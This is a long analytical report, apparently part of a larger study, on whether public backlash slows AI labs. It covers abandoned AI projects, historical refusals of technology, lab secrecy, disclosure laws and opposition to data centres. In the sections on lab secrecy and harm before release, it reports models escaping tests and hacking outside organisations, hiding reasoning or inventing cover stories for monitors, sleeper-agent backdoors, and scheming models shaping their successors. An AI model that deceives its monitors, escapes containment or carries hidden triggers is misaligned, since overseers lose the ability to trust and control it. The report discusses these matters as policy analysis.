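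On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. "I know many of you care about this topic," he wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. By then a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested after protests, according to The New Arab.

The staff had protested for months, but Microsoft acted only after journalists produced specific evidence that a customer was breaking Microsoft's rules. Public anger probably made the evidence harder to ignore, and the existing terms let executives act without taking a position on the war. The concession covered only certain services to one unit. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The digital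 rights group EFF wrote to Amazon and Google with similar concerns, and neither gave a substantive answer.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Famous cases may give a misleading picture of how often public resistance stops an AI project. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for a broader sample in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. They found 91 cases, about 4%, in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 85% of these, the system was already in use.

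Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. Feedback from people outside the project contributed to about half (Chappidi and Singh give 48 cases in their text and 45 in a table). This category combines social media outcry with expert criticism, investigative journalism and consultation that the organisation had invited, so the figures do not show how often collective resistance was decisive. Because the database collects controversies, public objections are more common in it than among all abandoned projects.

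To find quieter cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who worked on AI systems. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects but mentioned resistance in their detailed answers for only two. Users resisted a tool that produced COVID-19 travel warnings, and another team expected resistance from academics. Technical problems, lack of money and changing priorities were much more common. The project most like a frontier lab's was an organisation's attempt to build its own large language model. The organisation gave up because the model performed poorly, cost too much and needed scarce computing power, and because buying one was easier.

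Many apparent retreats were also temporary or partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later resumed tests in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept selling the software. Chappidi and Singh excluded such retreats from their 91 cases. Counting every suspension as a victory would therefore overstate what public pressure achieves.

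### When users want the riskier model

The public doesn't always press for caution. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and complained that they had lost a friend or a working partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. That April the company had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered users too much.

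This pressure came from paying customers who wanted a product back, and OpenAI responded within days because they could cancel. A general backlash would include many people who fear AI but don't use ChatGPT, and they have no subscription to cancel. The lawsuit over the sixteen-year-old's suicide, which concerned his conversations with GPT-4o, put pressure on OpenAI in the opposite direction, and the company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

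Even public hostility to AI may be of little use to people who worry about the most capable systems. Some critics think AI is an overpriced fraud and that talk of dangerous machines is marketing. They might support copyright claims or a ban on AI art, but would see little reason to delay a training run to prevent a catastrophe. Exaggerated attacks can also annoy people who find AI useful and push them towards groups that want faster progress.

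### From products to training

Almost all of these concessions limited who could buy a product or what they could do with it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft continued to invest in AI, as did Google after leaving Project Maven. Monsanto likewise continued to sell genetically modified crops after promising not to sell sterile seeds. OpenAI's pause in 2026 may be a better test of whether pressure affects development itself, but the company faced several pressures at the time.

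People who expect backlash to make labs more cautious can reply that limits on products also make training less profitable. Investors pay for a new model because they expect it to earn money, so if hospitals, schools and governments refused to buy it, the next one would be harder to finance. This argument is plausible for losses that large, but the police facial recognition business was far too small to test it.

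Product concessions may also leave a lab with staff and procedures that make later refusals easier. Microsoft's restrictions grew from a ban on sales to American police into a system for approving customers, and its terms of service gave it grounds to act in 2025. A similar process at a lab could give its safety staff more authority over releases. Extending that authority to training would be harder, because at that stage no customer has broken a rule and journalists usually cannot see the model.

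### Have societies ever refused a technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful general technologies almost always spread. The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press and Japan shut out much foreign technology, but both eventually gave in. If AI spreads as electricity and the printing press did, a protest movement can at most delay it.

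However, PauseAI is asking for a delay. The Ottomans resisted printing in Turkish until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, and a pause of even a few years could matter if researchers used it to make AI safer. The comparison with electricity is also questionable. Inventors in many places developed electricity, while frontier AI depends on a few companies with enormous data centres, which might make it easier to restrain.

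Opponents of Suleyman's view can point to technologies that people did refuse. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to prepare for experiments on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The flight would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected in February, and the project's advisory committee recommended a halt the next month. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Campaigners also helped turn Americans against aerosol cans containing chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before the United States banned most of these cans in 1978.

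Neither case involved an industry as determined as AI. The university research group had little money at stake and a reputation to protect. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from substitutes. A frontier lab has no safer product that would earn as much as its next model. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the scientific case against them was also much more settled than the case that AI could cause extinction is now.

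Competition between states is another difference, though governments have sometimes given up weapons that their rivals kept. Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb from the 1940s and had most of the knowledge it needed by the late 1950s. A grassroots campaign helped turn the public and much of the governing Social Democratic Party against the bomb, and Sweden abandoned the programme in the 1960s. Cost also mattered, as did doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter an attack or invite one. Swedish leaders could therefore stop without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American and Chinese leaders still treat falling behind in AI as the greater danger.

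## The view that backlash makes labs more secretive

A lab that fears the public could keep training its models but reveal less about its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly, predicts this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to build something stronger.

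### How a lab could hide AGI

Labs know about new capabilities before anyone else does. Kokotajlo guesses that they usually wait three to nine months before announcing one, and the delay for GPT-4 was seven months. He thinks lab leaders would wait longer once a model could do their researchers' work, because they would fear public anger, rivals speeding up, and a government order to stop.

Big secret projects tend to leak because many employees have to know about them. Google staff objected publicly in 2018 to Project Maven and to Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. But AGI could do much of the research itself, so a lab could limit knowledge of the AGI to a few teams, the leadership and security staff. Kokotajlo also expects the lab to tell the White House early. If an employee then exposed the project, a president who already backed it would probably treat them as a traitor.

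A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was safe. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely wrongly conclude that it was. If they were right, they would control a technology powerful enough to take over a government. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from Soviet spies.

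Kokotajlo used to think openness would speed up the race between labs. He changed his mind because he now believes rivals are going about as fast as they can. He wants labs to publish what their best internal models can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them, and let employees criticise the company's safety case in public. One reader commented on the essay that publicity would not spread power, because the US government could take over the project.

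The argument is incomplete as a forecast about backlash because public anger is only one of the three fears, and the other two would remain without it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) attributes the trend towards unreleased models to competition, since a lab gains little by selling rivals a tool that speeds up its own research.

### Four things to hide

Labs can withhold models, safety findings, site locations, and what their staff know. Protest would affect some of these more than others.

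Labs seem most likely to withhold safety findings. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, according to Fortune (2026). The news helped PauseAI UK's campaign grow, and by October European officials were questioning both companies. An executive could easily conclude that disclosing the incidents had hurt the company. Labs publish much of their safety research voluntarily, so they could publish less of it without breaking any law.

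Local opposition gives companies a similar reason to conceal where they plan to build data centres, and some developers already ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements. A company cannot hide a finished data centre, but it may only need to keep its plans from residents until it has its permits.

The effect on models is harder to predict. Launches attract critics, but they also bring in the sales that pay for the next training run, so a lab would have to fear the public a great deal to give them up. A lab can also disclose a model without releasing it. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release.

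Public attention may make it harder to silence staff. OpenAI used to threaten to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, within days of press reports about them. Lab employees have kept speaking out since. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described this in February, and Jacob Coxon spoke out on resigning from Anthropic that September. A hostile public gives such employees a larger audience, but it also gives a nervous company more reason to limit what each employee knows.

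### Harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains why testing just before release works less well for AI models than for cars, which endanger people once they are driven. While a model is still inside the company, a thief could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model might pursue a goal that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Ending internal use would stop the misuse, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as they exist.

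AI Frontiers adds that one bad model could corrupt its successors. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when given a particular trigger. If a saboteur planted similar behaviour in a model that helps to train others, it could spread through later generations. Protecting against such sabotage is expensive and slows work down. Google described the security of Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the most capable attackers in the world.

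Internal models may also have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the versions customers use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, warns that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could take over the work of building the next one. It also warns that a company could gain enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside the company noticed. The report recommends that labs test a model for scheming before staff use it, restrict who can use it, and tell selected officials what it can do.

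The dangers these three works described were mostly hypothetical when the works were published. They became less hypothetical in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's models attacked three outside organisations. No customer was involved in either case. The incidents are much better evidence that internal models can escape than that they could cause a catastrophe, because the damage was limited.

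A protest movement that delayed releases but not training could therefore increase the danger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, describes how this could happen. A lab uses one model to build a better one, and the first model shapes the goals of the second. By the time anyone tests the second model for release, the important mistake may already have happened. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models and has less idea of what is coming. When the post was published, Anthropic had been using the first version of Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public.

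The post is tentative about its conclusion. Public release also helps rival labs catch up and gives criminals a better tool. Delaying a launch might also be a first step towards slowing the rest of AI development. Campaigners who want to avoid the problem can direct their demands at training, as PauseAI does.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models, according to more than two dozen people cited in Mills's (2026) Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all.

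Their stated reason was fear of the models. Employees said the most advanced systems had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some systems hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which suggests that they saw pressure to release models as a bigger problem than pressure to keep secrets.

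This is weak evidence that backlash causes secrecy. A lab could still have both motives, because a real safety concern would give executives a respectable reason to keep a model away from critics. As with any delayed release, the test is whether the lab's own engineers keep using the model. Anthropic accepted part of this point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

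### British animal laboratories

British animal researchers hid from protesters. In June 1990 bombs exploded under the cars of a vet who worked at the Porton Down military laboratory and a researcher at the University of Bristol. The second bomb injured a baby in a pushchair. In 2004 activists stole the remains of a relative of a Staffordshire family that bred guinea pigs for laboratories, and the family gave up the business. The contractor building Oxford University's new animal laboratory withdrew in July 2004. When work resumed sixteen months later, the university kept the new builder's name secret.

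Campaigners harassed suppliers and investors too, most famously those of Huntingdon Life Sciences. Many universities and companies responded by leaving animals out of press releases, turning down interviews and keeping researchers' names off public documents. Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate centre in 2004, partly because of the cost of protecting it.

The attacks declined after Parliament created new offences in 2005 to protect animal research and police arrested leading activists in 2007. Silence had also caused problems, since the public mostly saw pictures and claims from opponents of the research. It didn't keep investigators out either, and in 2013 the campaign group BUAV published footage that an undercover worker had taken at Imperial College London. A 2012 poll had already suggested that support for animal experiments was falling, and more than 40 organisations promised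 that year to be more open.

Their promise became the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in May 2014, with 72 signatories at first and more than 120 later. Signatories agree to explain when, how and why they use animals, to tell the media and the public more, and to report each year on what they have done. They may still withhold details that would endanger staff. Many now publish films of their facilities and the number of animals they use.

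In Ipsos MORI's surveys for the government, about 44% of the public described animal research organisations as secretive in 2014, and about 38% did in 2018. Over the same period, the share who accepted animal experiments for medical research when there was no alternative hardly changed, at roughly two thirds. Openness seems to have reduced suspicion a little without making more people accept animal experiments, although there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the Concordat. The surge of new attacks that some institutions feared did not happen.

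Violence against individuals made these laboratories more secretive, and worry about losing the wider public's support helped make them more open. A peaceful mass movement might therefore make AI labs more open, while violence by a few people could make them more secretive. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat in November 2025 and advised staff not to wear its logo outside.

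The comparison fails in one important respect, which is government oversight. British animal researchers needed licences, and government inspectors visited them throughout the years when they kept quiet in public. No American or European regulator licenses training runs, so an AI lab that went quiet could be hiding its work from the government as well as the public.

### What the law makes labs disclose

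Disclosure laws have begun to close that gap, although much of what they require goes only to officials. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. The safety frameworks it requires must explain how companies protect unreleased weights and control internal use, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are normally due every three months, but developers can propose another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law also prohibits materially false statements about such risks, so a lab that hid a dangerous finding would risk a penalty as well as embarrassment.

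But the threshold for catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's whistleblower protection is also narrower than its supporters wanted. Late amendments limited which employees qualify (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*), and an engineer whose job does not involve safety may not be covered.

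California may go further. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems, and on 18 November the state recommended mandatory outside testing during training and an emergency power to shut models down. Legislators would still have to turn these recommendations into law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests.

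New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act exempts companies' reports on incidents and internal risks from public records requests, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028, officials will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

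Congress could still override state AI laws. A House draft in June proposed suspending them for three years, and a Senate draft in September would have replaced them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections, though a federal standard is possible.

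The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly sales. The maximum fine for a company with sales of $10 billion would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. In October, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

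*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. However, the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Stix and colleagues had already examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that officials could usually interpret "deploy" to include internal use. If the Commission succeeds with that reading, labs will be much less able to treat unreleased models as a private matter.

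Public anger can also produce disclosure laws. Incidents that might tempt a lab to be more secretive also gave California's governor a reason to demand more disclosure. It matters whether the secrecy or the law comes first, because a lab could stop volunteering information within days, while New York took almost a year to settle a bill its legislature had passed in June 2025.

### Leaks, investors and legitimate secrets

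A lab would struggle to keep quiet even without these laws. Mills's two dozen sources described models that their companies had not released. Investors also want evidence that a lab is ahead, and it is hard to provide that without showing what its best systems can do. Anthropic publicised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that one of its mathematicians had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Its stock market listing also means that shareholders could sue if it hides a serious problem.

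These pressures protect the public unevenly. A company will readily reveal that an internal model has proved a famous theorem, but a test in which the same model deceived its monitors might stay unpublished unless an employee leaked it. If Kokotajlo is right that very few people would need to work alongside AGI, leaks would also become rarer when they mattered most.

Some secrecy is desirable. Publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon would be reckless, and METR accepts that concealing a model's existence can make theft less likely. AI Frontiers suggests letting security companies use a new model in the months before its release to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have anything comparable. Both still want labs to disclose dangerous capabilities and the precautions they take. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on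 California's law, argues that governments should check companies' claims themselves. A regulator can do that without publishing anything a thief could use, but people who distrust the government as much as the labs would have little reason to be reassured.

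## The view that labs will move, and the fight over data centres

A data centre is much harder to hide than a model. A large one covers hundreds of acres and needs new power lines, so if the neighbours reject it, the company may have to build elsewhere. Some people expect labs to go further and move their computing, and eventually their researchers, to places where the public objects less or has less say. Even the threat of leaving could be useful to a lab. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said the company had no plans to go.

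### What can move, and how fast

A company's legal seat, the state or country whose company law governs it, is the easiest thing to move. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move its seat from Delaware to Texas, and the change took effect within days. But moving its seat would do little to help a lab escape safety rules. The AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company sells in Europe, wherever its seat is.

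A company can move its headquarters within months, though much of the company may stay behind. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto, California, to Austin, Texas, in 2021. In 2023 it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, where many of its engineers still worked.

Research teams are harder to move. Researchers have families and, if they come from abroad, often visas that depend on their employer. California also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher who wants to stay in San Francisco can join another lab nearby. A lab could open a foreign office and start hiring within months, but moving an established team would probably take a year or more, and the lab would probably lose some of its best people.

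A company can't move a finished data centre, although it could move the chips to another building. Building a new one often takes two years or more, largely because of the wait for electricity. But in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI started up 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. Training can take place far from customers, which widens the choice of sites, but a site abroad may need permission from the US government, which controls exports of the best AI chips to many countries.

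### Public opposition to data centres

In March 2026 about seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their area, and nearly half were strongly opposed. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, about two thirds opposed one in their community. Many of these people may object more to the data centre itself than to AI. Fortune (2026) quoted one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, saying of the cost of new power infrastructure, "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

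Opponents of data centres have also organised. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March, according to Fortune. The number then barely grew, reaching 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A petition against one Tennessee project collected more than 500,000 signatures that quarter, though people can sign online from anywhere.

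Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that seventeen ballot measures about data centres advanced during the 2026 election cycle. The briefing found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, but candidates of both parties were treating it as if it might.

### How many projects people have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. In the second quarter of 2026 the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, but these still made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

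These figures overstate how much computing power the country lost. A delayed project can still open, and a company can take a rejected plan to another county. The dollar values are what developers planned to spend, often over many years. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on political risk, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

A stricter count by the research firm Relae covers only cancellations. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Opponents have stopped a large amount of construction, but the industry is still growing fast. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion between them that year,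 much of it on data centres and chips.

Moving a project to the next town is also becoming harder. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centres through 2031, although nobody had proposed one there. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a report carried in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

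### Texas and Pennsylvania

Legislators in 14 states also responded by proposing statewide data-centre moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. New York later began a year-long moratorium on very large data centres.

The change in Texas was more surprising, because the state had courted the industry. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to audit every data centre waiting to join the state's main electricity grid before any of them could go ahead. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) put the requests to connect at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, with data centres accounting for about 90% of the total. Developers will never build most of what is in the queue. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*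 (Cobler, 2026) reported that the queue held more than 1,800 projects, but that the Texas Tribune had identified only 248 planned data centres in the state.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its review of new connections (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Energy analysts at BNEF warned that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

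In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data centre permits. A month later campaigners noticed that it was still approving some. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency resumed reviewing permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The pause had lasted less than eight weeks. ERCOT planned to report its full findings on 10 December.

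Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order on 18 August requiring data centre developers to pay their own energy costs, meet high environmental standards and win local approval. The state had more than 100 data centre proposals at the time, according to 6abc Philadelphia's *Pa. Governor Shapiro sets new requirements for data center projects* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states to build* that the order also took AI data centres off the state's fast track for permits.

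Aton and Marshall (2026), in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*, expected the order to stop new projects wherever local officials objected. That would amount to a de facto moratorium, in which construction halts because approvals stop, without a law banning it. But developers could still get round the rules, according to Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026).

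Both governors acted as the midterm elections approached and public opinion turned against data centres. Observer-Reporter's *Shapiro signs executive order limiting data center development* (2026) describes this pattern in several states. This is good evidence that broad opposition can change state policy within months, but the Texas permits suggest that the change may not outlast the election.

### What the companies offered

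Most companies offered money before they considered leaving. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, to stop asking for local property tax breaks, and to replenish more water than it used. OpenAI said the same month that it would cover its own energy costs, and Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres needed. In March several large technology companies signed a similar pledge at the White House.

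These promises cost little compared with the data centres themselves. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2025 that an AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $530 million, or roughly 1% of what the data centre cost to build. Grid upgrades would add to this, but a company would still lose far more if opposition left its chips in storage for a year. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost is high and the concession cost is low, so we would expect companies to concede.

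Several Texas operators committed to Abbott's standards within a week of his order, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). Such promises become more reliable when a state can refuse a connection to a company that breaks them.

Other responses have made opponents angrier. Developers have signed confidentiality agreements with local officials, for example, and some states now restrict these agreements. A company that builds its own gas power station can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but neighbours may also oppose the power station. TechRadar reported that some developers have sued to overturn local decisions.

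### Three refused sites

In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft wanted to build a data centre on 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin. Residents objected, and in October the company withdrew and said it would look for another site in the region. Its expansion moved a few miles to Mount Pleasant, where it already had a campus under construction and the village board approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres in January 2026.

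County officials signed confidentiality agreements about Project Blue, a data centre planned near Tucson, Arizona, and residents learned from a county memo that the likely user was Amazon's cloud division. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, switched the design from water cooling to air cooling and arranged to buy electricity from the local utility. State regulators approved the power contract that December.

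Google gave up its plan for a data centre on 468 acres in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, in September 2025, minutes before the council was due to vote on it. But Google kept its campus in Fort Wayne, about two hours' drive away.

Three well-publicised cases suggest that a company whose site is rejected looks first for a nearby one, where it can use the same power lines, contractors and political contacts, though so few prominent cases can't show what usually happens. Moving nearby depends on finding a town that will approve the project, so bans that towns adopt in advance could matter more than any single refusal.

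### The Gulf and outer space

In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of energy and money, and its residents cannot vote out a government for approving a data centre, so the site looks like an obvious way to avoid American opposition.

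Local opposition probably did not lead OpenAI to Abu Dhabi, though it may make such sites more attractive now. OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi project more than a year before Texas and Pennsylvania imposed their restrictions, while it was still expanding quickly in Texas. The partners also had other reasons for the project. An Abu Dhabi fund was investing in OpenAI's American data centres, and the US government wanted its allies to use American chips.

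The Gulf also has too little data-centre capacity so far to take in much of the labs' work. The whole five-gigawatt campus would replace about a tenth of the demand that BNEF thought the Texas audit could delay. A lab cannot escape the American government by moving to the Gulf, because the government can refuse to license the chips. War is another risk. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar.

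Plans for data centres in orbit are more closely connected to public opposition. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it had just asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Musk argued that electricity on Earth could not meet AI's needs "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". Residents of Memphis had been fighting xAI's gas turbines since 2024, which is consistent with his stated reason, but SpaceX also has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells rocket launches.

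Google gave a more technical reason for its own plan, Project Suncatcher, which is that a solar panel in a suitable orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Google announced the project in November 2025 and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Its researchers thought orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground if launch prices fell below $200 per kilogram, which they expected by the mid-2030s. That would be much too late to replace a site that a lab loses in 2026.

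### BASF leaves Germany

The German chemical company BASF moved research after years of public opposition. In January 2012 it announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, in south-west Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It closed two research sites, one in Germany and one in Sweden, and cut 140 jobs in Europe. Stefan Marcinowski, a member of BASF's board, said most European consumers, farmers and politicians still did not accept the technology, so it "does not make business sense" to develop crops only for Europe.

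The record supports this explanation, but customers in the Americas also drew BASF away from the European market. BASF's Amflora potato, modified to produce starch for industry, won European approval in 2010 after more than 13 years, and farmers then planted very little of it. But BASF had founded its modified-crop business in 1998, even though Europeans had opposed such crops since earlier in the 1990s. By 2012 it had a large research partnership with the American seed company Monsanto, and farmers in North and South America were buying modified seeds on a huge scale.

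The move was also partial, since BASF kept plant research in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium, and its main headquarters stayed in Germany. The opposition largely kept BASF's crops out of European fields, but it did not stop the company from developing crops for other continents.

A frontier lab would find it harder to move. BASF could move to a country that already had willing customers, experienced scientists and a friendly regulator. An American lab would have to leave the largest pool of AI researchers and many of its richest customers, and could still need American permission to take the best chips with it. The comparison fits a lab in a smaller country better, since it could move to the United States.

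### OpenAI and California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. OpenAI was trying to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and charities, unions and other groups were urging the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. Investors had made about $19 billion of funding conditional on the change. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

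The discussions were about this legal dispute and probably had little to do with the protests outside OpenAI's offices. Leaving California might not have helped, because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general was reviewing the same plan. Bonta let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October, after OpenAI had agreed to safety conditions and promised to stay in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

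During the same weeks, Governor Newsom signed California's frontier AI safety law, and no large lab left because of it. The episode suggests that executives consider moving when a state endangers their funding. It is weaker evidence that public hostility drives them out. The possibility of a move also gave Bonta a reason to bargain for a promise to stay.

### What a refused site does for safety

The fight over data centres is the clearest case of the public withholding something that labs need. A statewide moratorium also helps people who want AI to slow down because it binds every company that wants to build in the state. No lab then has to act alone, which is what the lunch-counter managers in Austin feared.

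The delay that opponents of data centres cause a lab depends on the share of its new capacity they block. As an invented example, suppose a lab's computing power would otherwise double every year. If opponents block a tenth of each year's additions, doubling takes about 13 months. If they block half, it takes more than 20. The lab would reach its third doubling about three months late in the first case and more than two years late in the second. Better algorithms would make up some of the lost time.

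A shortage of computing power would not necessarily make a lab more careful with what it has. The Texas order did not affect data centres that were already running, as the law firm Linklaters pointed out, so labs could keep training models in them. A lab short of chips could limit free users or cut back on safety research before it delayed its next model. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Journalists reported the next year that the team had never received it.

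The new rules also don't cover how labs test their models. Abbott's audit covers subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership. A company can meet the requirements in all five areas and then use the data centre to train a dangerous system. If it builds abroad instead, it may also have to protect the model's weights in a country whose government it trusts less.

A state could make a data centre's permit depend on third-party testing of the models it trains or runs, but this would be awkward to enforce. One data centre may serve hundreds of customers, and a lab can train a model in one state and run it in another. Officials also approve a building only once, though the models in it change every few months.

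## The view that backlash drives labs and governments together

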